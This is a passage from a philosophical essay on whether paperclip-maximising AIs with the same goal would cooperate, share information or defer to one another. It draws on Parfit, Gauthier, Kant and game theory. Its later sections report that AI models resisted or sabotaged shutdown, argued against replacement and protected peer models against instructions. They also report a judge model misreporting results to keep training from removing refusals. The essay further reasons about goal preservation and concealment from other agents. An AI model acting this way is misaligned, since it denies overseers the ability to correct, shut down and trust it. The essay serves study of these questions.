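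Pearce holds that agony is disturbing by nature, so a mind that fully understood it could not be indifferent to it. On his view, someone who enjoys watching others suffer misrepresents what the sufferers feel. Yudkowsky, who held a similar view when he was young but gave it up in 2003, disagreed. He argued that a paperclip maximiser could predict everything Pearce would do and write about happiness without being happy or sympathetic. Pearce could define "understanding" to include being moved, but then nobody could understand a paperclip maximiser with feelings without wanting to make paperclips above all else.

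One commenter suggested that a machine that modelled a suffering person in enough detail would contain the suffering. That may well be true, but another commenter pointed out that this would change nothing unless the suffering part had some control over the machine's plans.

The two sides were closer than they sounded. Pearce granted that a "narrow" superintelligence might turn cows and humans into paperclips with no insight into what this meant for them. That is nearly all the defender of indifference needs, because a machine can be extremely good at making paperclips without that insight. Pearce also mentioned in the thread that drugs can produce bliss without desire. This is hard to reconcile with his main claim, since a mind that can feel bliss and want nothing could presumably understand bliss firsthand and still want nothing, though pain may be different. In any case, Pearce was concerned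 with creatures that have experiences. If B feels nothing, there is no suffering for A to understand when B says it wants steel.

So none of these philosophers has shown that a paperclip maximiser contradicts itself. Their arguments are stronger when applied to people, who resent mistreatment and make claims on one another, and who would find the premises harder to reject. But a consistent paperclip maximiser doesn't prove that there are no external reasons. Someone who believes in them can say that A ignores reasons it has, much as a colour-blind driver can reason flawlessly and still miss a red light. Williams assumed that a reason must be able to move an agent through deliberation, and some of his opponents reject that assumption.

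The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem for those who side with Williams or Hume. Most people believe that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they want, and that if an act is wrong, there is a reason not to do it. Together, these beliefs contradict the Humean theory. One way to avoid the contradiction is to say that it would be wrong of A to melt down a family's car even though A has no reason not to. This dispute hardly matters for predicting what A will do, because A won't act on a reason that can't motivate it.

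### What anyone owes Clippy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reverses the question and asks what people owe to Clippy's preferences. In one essay, he imagined a Clippy who lies awake at night hoping that more paperclips get made. He would be happy to make her a few, even if she never found out. But when he imagined her without feelings, as only a mobile factory with clever software, he lost his sympathy. This made him uneasy, because the factory seems to have preferences too, and preferences were supposed to be what counted.

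He was surer that he didn't want to satisfy as many preferences as possible, whatever they were. If distant star systems contained enough paperclip maximisers, that aim would require people to build paperclip factories for them instead of saving lives. If the universe contained enough sadists, the same aim would require someone to suffer in a patch of desert that none of them would ever see.

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith argues that good people treat what others want as a reason in itself, with some weight. If you woke up among aliens who didn't want you to kill them, that alone would be a reason not to kill them. He pictures a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. If they grew rich by honest means and turned most of the galaxies into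 paperclips, Carlsmith would consider it a catastrophic waste. But he thinks it would be a very different kind of wrong from killing people for their atoms, and would not justify responding with the same violence.

He also gives practical grounds for restraint. When agents with different values have roughly comparable power, secure boundaries save resources they would otherwise waste on conflict. He does not claim that many other kinds of agent would come to share the ethic itself, which is a human one. A paperclip maximiser that lacks it has not made a mistake in reasoning, but the practical grounds could still appeal to any agent with something to lose.

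### Restraint out of self-interest

David Gauthier built a theory of morality on grounds of this second kind. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he accepted that rational agents maximise their own utility, and argued that they would do better by becoming *constrained maximisers*. A constrained maximiser keeps its side of a bargain if it expects its partner to keep theirs, even when it could gain by cheating. Gauthier called an agent that cheats whenever cheating pays a *straightforward maximiser*.

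The payoff table for the nickel and cobalt trade shows when constraint pays. Suppose a machine meets partners at random from a population in which a fraction $r$ are constrained. Two constrained machines recognise each other with probability $p$, and otherwise neither ships. A straightforward machine fools a constrained one into shipping with probability $q$. The average payoffs are

$$\text{constrained: } 1 + 2rp - (1-r)q \qquad\qquad \text{straightforward: } 1 + 4rq$$

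If half the population is constrained, $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.2, a constrained machine averages 1.7 and a straightforward one 1.4. If $q$ rises to 0.4, the averages become 1.6 and 1.8, so the straightforward machine does better. Gauthier's case therefore depends on how well agents can read one another. He thought that people are "translucent", neither transparent nor opaque, and that this is often sufficient.

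Critics reply that an agent does best by seeming constrained and then cheating, and that a disposition may be worth having even though the acts it leads to are irrational. An AI system that can alter its own goals may have an answer that people lack. One commenter in the *Decision Theory FAQ* thread considered a Clippy that faced humans strong enough to destroy it. If it could neither deceive them nor find an easier way to win their cooperation, it might rewrite itself to value both paperclips and morality, because that would lead to more paperclips than being destroyed.

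Gauthier does not challenge the first premise of the argument for indifference, since his agents restrain themselves only because it serves their own ends. But even on that premise, the commenter's Clippy would have a reason, based entirely on paperclips, to become an agent that cares about something else. Once it had done so, it might give weight to what humans want even when no paperclips were at stake.

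## Sharing a goal and wanting the same thing for oneself

Most of the arguments so far would apply to any two agents, but the question in the thread was about machines with much the same goal. Agents with "the same goal" can be allies or rivals. *The Critique of Practical Reason* (Kant, 1788) gives the example of Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V, who both wanted Milan. Francis pledged, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". The two rulers fought several wars over Milan because each wanted it for himself.

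Kant rejected the argument that, because everyone desires happiness, this desire could serve as a universal law. He replied that people who all desire happiness want different things, since each wants his own. Their purposes may happen to be compatible, but sharing the desire does not ensure this. When Charles V said that he wanted Milan, Francis I learned that he had a rival, whereas he would have learned that he had an ally if a French general had said that he wanted Milan for Francis.

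### Goals that mention their holder

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit introduced the terms philosophers now use for this difference. He calls a moral theory *agent-neutral* if it gives everyone common aims, and *agent-relative* if it gives different people different aims. Nagel had drawn much the same distinction in 1970. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his test, a reason is agent-relative if the principle behind it, stated in full, sets a condition that mentions the person who has the reason, and agent-neutral if it doesn't. If you have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, since that condition doesn't mention you. You would have as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. If your reason is that the call would make *your* friend happy, it is agent-relative.

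The same test works for goals. An *agent-neutral goal* makes no reference to whoever holds it, and the simplest ones, such as "more paperclips exist", name no agent at all. An *agent-relative goal*, such as "I own more paperclips", refers back to its holder. It is also called *indexical*, because what "I" refers to depends on who is speaking. If $n_j(o)$ is the number of paperclips that machine $j$ owns in outcome $o$, the two goals of machine $i$ are

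$$\text{agent-neutral: } U_i(o) = \sum_j n_j(o) \qquad\qquad \text{agent-relative: } U_i(o) = n_i(o)$$

The right-hand side of the agent-neutral formula doesn't contain $i$, so every machine with that goal ranks all outcomes in the same order. The agent-relative formula is also the same for every machine, but it gives each one its own ranking.

Agent-relative goals need not be selfish. One of Parfit's examples is deception. Someone who wants there to be less deception in the world might tell one lie to prevent several, while someone whose aim is not to deceive others would refuse. An AI system trained to be honest could end up with either goal, and its developers would have trouble telling which from ordinary conversation.

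### Why common aims cannot defeat themselves

Parfit asked whether people could do worse by a theory's own standards because they all followed it. He calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if people are certain to achieve its aims less well when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does, or if they can achieve its aims best only by not following it. You successfully follow an agent-neutral theory when you do whichever of your available acts makes the outcome best, given what the others do. Parfit argues that such a theory can't be self-defeating in either way.

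1. Suppose that the acts of a group together produce the best possible outcome, as judged by their common aims.
2. Then no member could have improved the outcome by acting differently.
3. So every member has successfully followed the theory.
4. So the best outcome never requires anyone to disobey, and it can't be certain that universal success will lead to a worse one.

The argument works only if everyone ranks outcomes the same way. Francis and Charles have no best outcome in common, so it doesn't apply to them.

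Even for agents with common aims, Parfit's result is weaker than it seems. He gives a case in which two people each choose among three acts. In the version below, two paperclip maximisers face the same choice, and each entry is the total number of paperclips they produce.

| | B follows plan 1 | B follows plan 2 | B follows plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A follows plan 1** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **A follows plan 2** | 0 | 8 | 10 |
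| **A follows plan 3** | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If both machines follow plan 1, each is doing the best it can given what the other is doing, because switching alone would reduce the total to zero. But they get only 6 when they could have had 10. Even if both followed plan 2, they would do better, with a total of 8. Each would then be making a mistake, though, since it could raise the total to 10 by switching to plan 3. Parfit concludes that common aims can fail to direct people towards the best outcome, though they don't direct people away from it.

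A message can make up for this. If B announces that it will follow plan 3, A's best reply is plan 2, and B has nothing to gain by misleading A. So even two machines with exactly the same agent-neutral goal can have a strong reason to listen to each other.

Parfit's result is also about acts, not dispositions. He thought a population of "pure do-gooders", who always try to bring about the best outcome, might make the world worse because of the kind of people they would have to be. One of his reasons is that someone who wants a person dead easily believes that the death would be for the best. A firm reluctance to kill may therefore do more good than judging each case separately. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser that tends to overestimate the benefits of melting down its neighbours might make more paperclips if it had a strong disposition against melting them down.

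### One ore deposit, two ways of counting

Suppose A and B take ore from the same deposit, and each can either share it or grab as much as possible. If both share, each makes 5 paperclips. If only one grabs, it makes 7 and the other makes 1. If both grab, they waste most of the ore in the scramble and make 2 each.

| | B shares | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **A grabs** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

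If each machine counts only its own paperclips, this is a prisoner's dilemma. By grabbing, A gets 7 instead of 5 if B shares, and 2 instead of 1 if B grabs. The same is true for B, so both grab and each gets 2.

Now suppose each machine counts all paperclips, whoever makes them. Only the totals matter.

| | B shares | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 10 | 8 |
| **A grabs** | 8 | 4 |

Sharing is now A's best choice whatever B does, because 10 is more than 8 and 8 is more than 4. The same holds for B, so both share. The deposit and the machines' abilities have not changed, and in both versions each machine could truthfully say, "I want more paperclips."

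The two kinds of machine can also meet. If A counts all paperclips and B counts only its own, A shares, B grabs, and the total is 8. A doesn't want to retaliate, because grabbing back would reduce the total to 4, but it would give up anything less than 2 paperclips to get B to share. A wants B's factory to do well, while B cares about A's factory only if it affects B's own output.

Many goals fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose A counts each of its own paperclips fully and each of B's with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

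$$U_A = n_A + w\,n_B$$

If B shares, A gets $5 + 5w$ from sharing and $7 + w$ from grabbing, so sharing is at least as good when $w \ge 1/2$. If B grabs, A gets $1 + 7w$ from sharing and $2 + 2w$ from grabbing, so sharing is at least as good when $w \ge 1/5$. Sharing is therefore better whatever B does when $w > 1/2$, and at exactly 1/2 it ties with grabbing if B shares.

Below a weight of 1/5, A grabs regardless of what B does. Between 1/5 and 1/2, A's best choice is the opposite of B's. At a weight of 0.3, for example, if B shares, grabbing is worth 7.3 to A and sharing 6.5. If B grabs, sharing is worth 3.1 and grabbing 2.6. In this range, A needs to know what B will do, so a believable statement from B can change A's action. B also has a motive to say that it will grab. Outside this range, A does the same thing whatever B says. Step (4) of the argument for indifference, that statements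 never change the best action, is therefore true of this choice both for very selfish machines and for machines that count every paperclip.

The threshold is 1/2 because, when B shares, grabbing gains A 2 paperclips and costs B 4, and A holds back once $w$ times B's loss is at least as large as A's gain. Partial concern for the other side can therefore prevent a conflict that wastes a lot. It does much less when the two sides want a fixed prize. If Milan was worth as much to Charles as to Francis, then, leaving aside the cost of war, Francis would still have wanted it for himself unless he gave Charles's rule as much weight as his own.

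### Good intentions with the same structure

Agents with admirable aims can have the same problem. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, discusses a case from the philosophers Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau. Charlie and Debbie each have a desire to kill that will lead them to kill three children. Each also has a drug that would prevent one of their own killings if they took it, or two of the other's if they gave it away. If each aims only to kill as few people as possible personally, each takes their own drug and kills two children. If they had given each other their drugs, each would have killed one.

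Parfit noticed the same pattern in ordinary morality, which tells parents to protect their own children first. Two parents may each be able to save either their own child from a small harm or the other's child from a greater one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm. He proposed adding a rule that each person should do what would be better for everyone if enough others will do it too. That rule gives a parent a reason to find out what the other parent intends. Several critics replied that ordinary morality already contains rules or assumptions that prevent the problem.

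Someone can amend a moral theory because it might be mistaken, but a machine that counts only its own paperclips has no similar reason to amend its goal, since nothing is wrong with the goal by its own standard. Hammerton shows how to build Parfit's idea into an agent's ranking of outcomes, so that each agent ranks cooperation highest in cases of this kind. For a machine, adopting this ranking would mean changing its goal. It might still do that for strategic reasons, like the Clippy that rewrites itself to avoid destruction.

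### The same origin and the same reasoning

AI systems can also be alike in origin. Two copies of a model have the same *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs* why this does not settle what the copies want. Their subject is how the law could hold AI agents responsible when a single task may involve dozens of copies. They imagine two threads, or separate running conversations, of the model Claude. One is asked to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Arbel and colleagues find it hard to say whether the threads would cooperate. Both might be fairly happy as long as someone books a flight, or each might fight for its own destination.

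If each thread has its own user, both may have the same goal in words, "help my user". When both users want the last seat on a plane, the threads are in the position of Francis and Charles. *Worse Together* (2026) tested groups of AI agents in four environments and found that they often did worse when separate agents served different users than when a single coordinator served everyone, though the size and even the direction of the difference depended on the model and the environment. Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because the causes included unfinished work and requests that never reached the agent.

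Agents can also be similar in how they reason, and this can cause problems even when their interests don't conflict. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine jobs were waiting and identical agents chose between an option that could handle six and one that could handle two. In all 24 runs where the agents saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger option. They completed six jobs, when a better division could have completed eight. As in Parfit's table of plans, the agents missed the best outcome, but here it was because they all reacted to the same evidence in the same way. In another version, each agent received a private number and had to take the smaller option if the number was below 0.22. This rule assigns about two agents in nine to the smaller option, which matches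 its capacity.

Reasoning in similar ways can also help agents cooperate, even if their goals conflict. But it would help only through what each agent can infer about the other's choice, and it wouldn't turn an agent-relative goal into a shared one.

### What counts as "itself"

In the comments on *How best to show dying is bad*, Clippy explained why one clippy would make way for another. It said that a paperclip maximiser sees a newer clippy more as an extension of itself than as a different being, and that a clippy identifies with any being "to the extent that the being instantiates clippyness".

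Perplexed asked what clippyness consists of. He agreed that the machines' final values must match, but said that clippys far apart will inevitably know different things, which makes it hard to think of them as a single self. He added that they might not count as a single self in law either. A clippy spanning two planets that go to war may run into legal trouble, however strongly it feels that it is one being. Clippy replied only that this was not the kind of identity it meant.

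Perplexed's objections point to practical difficulties that don't change what the clippys want. Two clippys that disagree about where the ore is still want the same outcome, and they can share what they know. Until they do, they may get in each other's way. Parfit's result doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each agent does what is in fact best. Similarly, if a court can seize one clippy's steel to pay another's debts, both should take that into account when they decide where to keep it.

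Identity hardly matters to a machine with an agent-neutral goal. Clippy would give its steel to a more productive clippy whether it thought of that machine as itself, a relative or a stranger. Identity becomes important when the goal refers to the machine that has it. A machine that wants to make paperclips *itself*, but counts every clippy as itself, will treat other clippys as an agent-neutral machine would. If it identifies with them only partially, the degree of identification works like the weight $w$, so a machine that identifies at least halfway with its neighbour would share the ore in the example above.

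Arbel and colleagues show why this matters for influencing such agents. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as *either* of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and may give Betty her property to keep it safe from the courts. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Similarly, if a developer threatens to shut down any copy of a model that misbehaves, the threat will do little to deter a copy that expects the others to keep pursuing the same goal.

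Arbel and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI systems that control money and computing power. Suppose a Claude thread examines its own motives and finds that it wants all Claude threads together to help their users. It infers that an exact copy would want this too, so it can copy itself and share control of its resources. A thread that wants to be the one who helps would also learn from introspection what its copies want, but it would then have a reason to keep them away from the resources, since each copy would try to take them and do the helping itself.

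Wanting reward works the same way. Suppose training has left an AI system wanting a high score for its own work. An exact copy also wants a high score for its own work, but raising one copy's score doesn't raise the other's. In the ore example, these copies would place zero weight on each other's output. They could swap places without either behaving differently, but this similarity doesn't help them when only one can have the reward. If their developers gave both copies a single joint score, their interests would coincide without any change to their parameters.

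Survival can be either kind of goal. If an AI wants this particular running process to continue, it and its copy are rivals for the last available server. A paperclip maximiser usually has a reason to resist shutdown too, because it can't make paperclips once it is off. But like Perplexed's obsolete machine, it should willingly give up the server to a copy that would make more paperclips. You can't tell which goal a machine has by watching it resist shutdown. You would learn more from how it responds to an offer to replace it with a better copy.

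Arbel and colleagues cite some suggestive evidence from 2025. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt said that the model was the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That may be right, but a model that cared only about its task might react the same way, because no other copy could finish the task.

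What an AI counts as itself also affects what developers can usefully promise it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because models may try to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this will work only if the AI counts its weights as itself. A thread that cares about its own conversation and its own user may lose everything it wants when that conversation ends, even if Anthropic keeps the weights forever.

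## When an agent says it no longer shares the goal

Machines that count every paperclip get along well as long as they all still want paperclips. In the comments on *How best to show dying is bad*, Clippy imagined a clippy announcing that it no longer wants to turn metal into paperclips, and that it will attach itself to a powerful mechanism that prevents it from ever starting again. Clippy asked whether the humans would say that the other clippys should respect that decision.

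Clippy meant this as a challenge. The commenters were looking for ways to talk Mowshowitz's father out of accepting death, and Clippy wanted to know why they would do that if they cared about him getting what he valued.

A user called Armok_GoB answered that clippys don't stop wanting paperclips without a cause, and that a few days earlier the same machine would have been horrified at the idea and would have tried to ensure that something forced it back to work. Armok_GoB thought the most likely cause was a small random malfunction in a mind still mostly configured for making paperclips, and might force the machine back against its current will. Clippy asked whether the father had also changed suddenly or had always thought this way. Another commenter would have told the dissenting clippy "Oh, okay", but only because that commenter didn't value paperclips.

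### Deferring, caring and changing

These answers involve three attitudes that people tend to confuse. You *defer* to a preference if you treat the fact that someone has it as a reason to satisfy it. A waiter defers to a customer who orders soup, and doesn't mind whether the customer wants soup or salad. You can also *care which preference someone has*. A doctor may want her patients to want to quit smoking, and feel no obligation to fetch cigarettes for those who don't. Or you can *try to change* a preference, through argument, treatment or force. The doctor may care and still not try if she thinks a lecture would only make the patient stubborn.

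Let A be a paperclip maximiser with an agent-neutral goal, and B the machine that wants to stop. A doesn't defer to B's preference, because A's goal gives no weight to whether B gets what it wants. But A isn't indifferent to that preference, because B will make more paperclips if it wants them. A will therefore try to change B's mind whenever it expects that to result in more paperclips overall.

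A also gives no special authority to what B used to want, and treats it only as evidence about how B works and how hard B would be to restore. By contrast, when a person has asked in advance for treatment during a future illness, we may take that as a kind of consent, even if they later object. Armok_GoB's point about what the machine would have wanted a few days earlier sounds like a similar argument.

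### Why goal preservation extends to other machines

In *The basic AI drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) predicted that AI systems would try to approximate rational economic behaviour. He concluded that this would lead almost all of them to protect their utility functions from modification, though he discussed some exceptions. Bostrom later called this *goal-content integrity*. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists it, along with self-preservation and acquiring resources, among Bostrom's instrumental values, which would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.

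This is why A would refuse the engineer's offer to make it want staples. B would also make fewer paperclips if its goal changed, so A has the same kind of reason to keep B wanting paperclips. The strength of that reason depends on how productive each machine is. If A counted only its own paperclips, it would still protect its own goal, but it wouldn't have this reason to protect B's. In that case, if the two machines shared an ore deposit, A would benefit from B's retirement and might even help B fit the mechanism.

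In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper illustrates this with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose her goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the wall stays unfinished, but by then she no longer wants it blue, so she never seems to fail by her own standard. The critic replies that she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and is giving up something she needs to achieve it.

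The critic's reply looks right for an agent that, like A, judges the whole future by the goal it has now. But the timing problem doesn't arise between A and B, whoever is right about Marian. If B stops, A will still want paperclips when B would have made them. In this respect, an agent has a stronger case for protecting another machine's goal than for protecting its own.

A more serious limit applies to agents with several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that serving one of an agent's goals need not serve all of them taken together. An AI that wanted paperclips but also wanted to avoid coercing other machines might leave B alone. Developers can also try to build agents that accept changes to their goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a *recursively corrigible* goal as one that accepts updates and gives the agent no incentive to create other agents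 whose goals don't accept them. This definition covers machines A might build but doesn't obviously cover B, which A didn't build, so A could let its developers retrain it and still try to stop them from retraining B.

### The choice in paperclips

Suppose B would make 100 paperclips if it went back to work. Repairing B would use resources worth 20 paperclips to A and succeed with probability 0.7, so A would gain 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 paperclips on average. Dismantling B for its metal would yield 30, and leaving it alone would yield none. If B resisted, the repair would use another 30 paperclips' worth of resources.

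| | B accepts repair | B resists repair |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B alone** | 0 | 0 |
| **A repairs B** | 50 | 20 |
| **A dismantles B** | 30 | 30 |

A repairs a B that cooperates and dismantles one that resists. A makes the same choices even if it can still use the metal after a failed repair. That adds 0.3 × 30 = 9 to the value of repair, which becomes 59 if B cooperates and 29 if it resists. The 29 is just below the 30 from dismantling.

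These figures assume that resistance makes repair harder but not dismantling, which is plausible because a repaired machine has to survive the process in working order. If B could make both more expensive by the same amount, A would prefer repair to dismantling, and would leave B alone once the added cost exceeded 50. An observer might then mistake A's restraint for respect. (If B had something to offer, A might also trade with it.)

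Clippy's question about whether the change was sudden matters because the answer affects the chance that repair will work. Suppose repair works with probability 0.85 if B has a simple fault and 0.1 if its new goal is settled. If A is 80% sure of a fault, the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.7, as in the table. If A learns that B has held its view for years and lowers the chance of a fault to 30%, the overall chance falls to about 0.33. Repair is then worth only 12.5, and A dismantles B even if it doesn't resist. A therefore treats the stability of B's view as a reason to stop trying to change its mind and use it for parts, whereas we usually take a person's stable, considered wish as a reason to respect it.

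The binding mechanism makes matters worse for B. If the mechanism would reduce the chance of a successful repair to 0.1, attempting a repair would then lose A 10 paperclips on average, so A has to act before B installs it, and B's announcement gives A time to do so. A dissenter that understands A would do better to say nothing until the mechanism is in place, so A shouldn't take its neighbours' silence as agreement.

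### When the obsolete machine gives way

The same calculation can lead a machine that still shares the goal to have itself dismantled, as Perplexed's obsolete paperclip maximiser did. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* treats this as a rare exception to self-preservation.

Clippy accepted Perplexed's reasoning but added a condition. The old machine can't be certain that the newer one is a paperclip maximiser, so it must also work out how reliable that belief is. Clippy said there is a *certainty threshold* beyond which it will give way.

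Suppose the old machine would make 100 more paperclips if it kept running, and a successor could use its parts to make 250. A successor with some other goal would make none. If $q$ is the probability that the successor shares the goal, the old machine should give way when $250q > 100$, or when $q$ is above 0.4. That is far from certainty. But a successor with a different goal might also melt down paperclips that already exist. If it would destroy 500 of them, the condition becomes

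$$250q - 500(1-q) > 100$$

and the threshold rises to 0.8. What the old machine needs to know is therefore how much damage an impostor could do, as well as how likely it is to be one.

As with the steel, it's worth giving up some paperclips to find out before choosing. If $q$ is 0.7, the old machine keeps running without a test and makes 100 paperclips. With a perfect test, it would give way 70% of the time and keep running otherwise, for an average of 0.7 × 250 + 0.3 × 100 = 205. It should be willing to give up as many as 105 paperclips for the test, and it has to run the test before giving way because it can't reverse its own dismantling.

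Anthropic's *Deprecation commitments* reports similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4. In fictional scenarios where it faced replacement, the model argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement did not share its values. A machine with a certainty threshold would do this, but so would a model that had learned from human writing how people feel about being succeeded by someone who will undo their work.

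### Whether the dissenter might be right

So far A has treated B's dissent as a fact about B, but if the two machines have a common origin, A might also learn something about itself from it. Suppose engineers gave both machines the same specification, and both have been producing bent wires. B has stopped because it has concluded that the wires aren't paperclips, since they don't hold paper. B thinks both machines have misread their goal, and A should at least consider that possibility before it acts.

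The evidence could be strong. Suppose A begins with a 10% chance that it has misread the specification. B would dissent with probability 0.6 if so, and with probability 0.05 otherwise, through some fault of its own. After B speaks, the chance that A is mistaken is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.57$$

If a second machine dissents independently, the probability rises to about 0.94. Two machines with the same manufacturing defect would not be independent, so the second would add much less evidence. If A is about to make 1,000 bent wires, it has good reason to question B first, and dismantling B would destroy the best available source of evidence.

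This is the best objection to treating a dissenter as a broken tool, but it depends on what A's goal is. If A wants to make whatever the specification describes, it can be wrong about what that is, and B can correct it. The same is true if A wants whatever it would endorse after careful thought. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to want to clarify their goals. His *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) gives the example of a chess-playing system that also has to play checkers and must decide how to weigh one game against the other. A machine that hasn't settled such a question could learn from how a similar machine settled it.

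But if A simply wants bent wires, B's discovery about the specification does not change what A wants. A may learn that its makers wanted something else, but that matters to A only if they might switch it off. And if B gave up bent wires after long thought about whether they were worth making, A has learned that this line of thought can lead machines like itself to give up the goal. A now has a reason to avoid the subject and to keep B away from the others.

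Even where the objection succeeds, A listens to B only because B may have noticed something about A's own goal. This isn't deference, since A would change course just as readily if an old manual revealed the same error. The practical difference is still large, because a machine that thinks it may have misread its goal will keep a dissenter intact and hear it out, which would look a lot like respect from outside.

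### Models that protect other models

Current AI models are not single-minded optimisers, but researchers have begun to test whether they protect one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues report that all eight models they studied in 2026 disobeyed their instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown, without being asked to protect it. They did this even for a model they recognised as uncooperative. Protection was stronger for more cooperative models, with rates reaching 99%. A separate study by researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford, described in the Bulgarian news report *ИИ иска право на самозащита* ("AI wants the right to self-defence"), found that agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases.

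Goal preservation extended to other machines doesn't easily explain this, because a machine that protects others only because they serve its goal has little reason to save an uncooperative one. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, which reproduced the main effect in five models, also found that models protected a human employee from being fired about as much as they protected an AI from shutdown, which counts against any special loyalty among AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, lists the explanations the original researchers considered: role-playing, patterns from the training data, an overly broad idea of harm picked up in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. Song told him that they didn't know which was correct.

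Another result comes closer to A's attitude towards B. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in every case, so the correct answer was no. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74.4% of the time when the correct answer would help train such refusals out of future models, but only 3.3% of the time when the correct answer would help reinforce them. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong answers, between about 1% and 14%, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so this isn't a fair ranking.

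Here the judge's answer depended on what future models would come to value, as goal preservation predicts. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the future model as a version of themselves, so part of the effect may be ordinary self-protection. Their motive was also at least partly moral. For example, they objected to training an AI to help with mass surveillance. Many declined to answer when the researchers gave them that option, whereas a paperclip maximiser would decline only if that led to more paperclips.

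## What agents can tell each other, and when it can be believed

Suppose A and B both want as many paperclips as possible to exist, and each already knows this about the other. If B tells A "I want paperclips", this doesn't change A's beliefs or decisions. But A still doesn't know what B will do next or what B has learned about the ore, and A's best action may depend on both. In *How best to show dying is bad*, Perplexed remarked that all agents with clippy values will want to share information, to the extent that it is convenient.

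### Settling on the same plan

Suppose A and B each build half of a factory, and each can follow either of two standards, High or Low. Two High halves make a factory that produces 10 million paperclips, and two Low halves make one that produces 1 million. Halves built to different standards don't fit together and produce nothing. Game theorists call this *Hi-Lo*.

| | B builds High | B builds Low |
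|---|---|---|
| **A builds High** | 10 | 0 |
| **A builds Low** | 0 | 1 |

Both should build High, but this is hard to derive from the rule "do whatever makes the most paperclips, given what the other does". If both build Low, each is still following the rule, like the machines that got stuck at 6 in Parfit's table of three plans. The legal philosopher Donald Regan made this point in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) about people who all want to do the most good. Regan proposed instead that each agent should cooperate with whoever else is willing, to produce the best result they can together, given what the non-cooperators do. An agent has to find out who is willing before it can follow this rule.

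An agent that maximises expected utility is in a slightly better position. If $p$ is the probability that B builds High, then High is worth $10p$ to A and Low is worth $1-p$, so A should build High whenever $p$ is above 1/11. But two machines from a region where everyone has always built Low might each be more than 10/11 sure that the other will build Low.

A single message can solve the problem, even if it is *cheap talk*, a message that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and can't be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that a speaker may have reason to tell the truth even when lying carries no direct penalty, because a misinformed listener makes mistakes that may hurt the speaker too.

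In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. If they can't talk, they may both end up at the station, because it is the place everyone thinks of first. If Susan can say "I'm off to Eatery 2", Roberto can work out that she would want him to believe this only if it were true, since a lie would leave her eating alone. They call such a message *self-signaling*. The message is also *self-committing*, because Susan has a reason to go to Eatery 2 once she thinks Roberto believes her. "I am building High" is both self-signaling and self-committing when B says it to A.

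Even so, it can be rational for A to ignore B. If A treats B's messages as noise, B has no reason to make them informative, and A loses nothing by ignoring uninformative messages. Neither gains by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium, which game theorists call a *babbling equilibrium*. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) points out that cheap talk can break down this way even between agents with identical interests. The indifferent clippy that TheOtherDave imagined is therefore consistent with rational choice, provided that its neighbours' messages carry no information.

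Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd for speakers who share a language. In theory, Susan could say "swordfish" for one restaurant and "sauerkraut" for another, and Roberto would have to guess the code. In practice, people start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Clippys can start from usual meanings too because they have CLIP, but machines without a common language would first have to develop one.

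### One goal and different beliefs

Two clippys may also disagree about the facts. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two agents must assign the same probability to a claim if three conditions hold. First, they start with the same *prior*, the set of probabilities an agent has before it sees any evidence. Second, they both revise it by Bayes' rule. Third, their current probabilities for the claim are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The result holds even if the agents have seen different evidence and haven't shared it.

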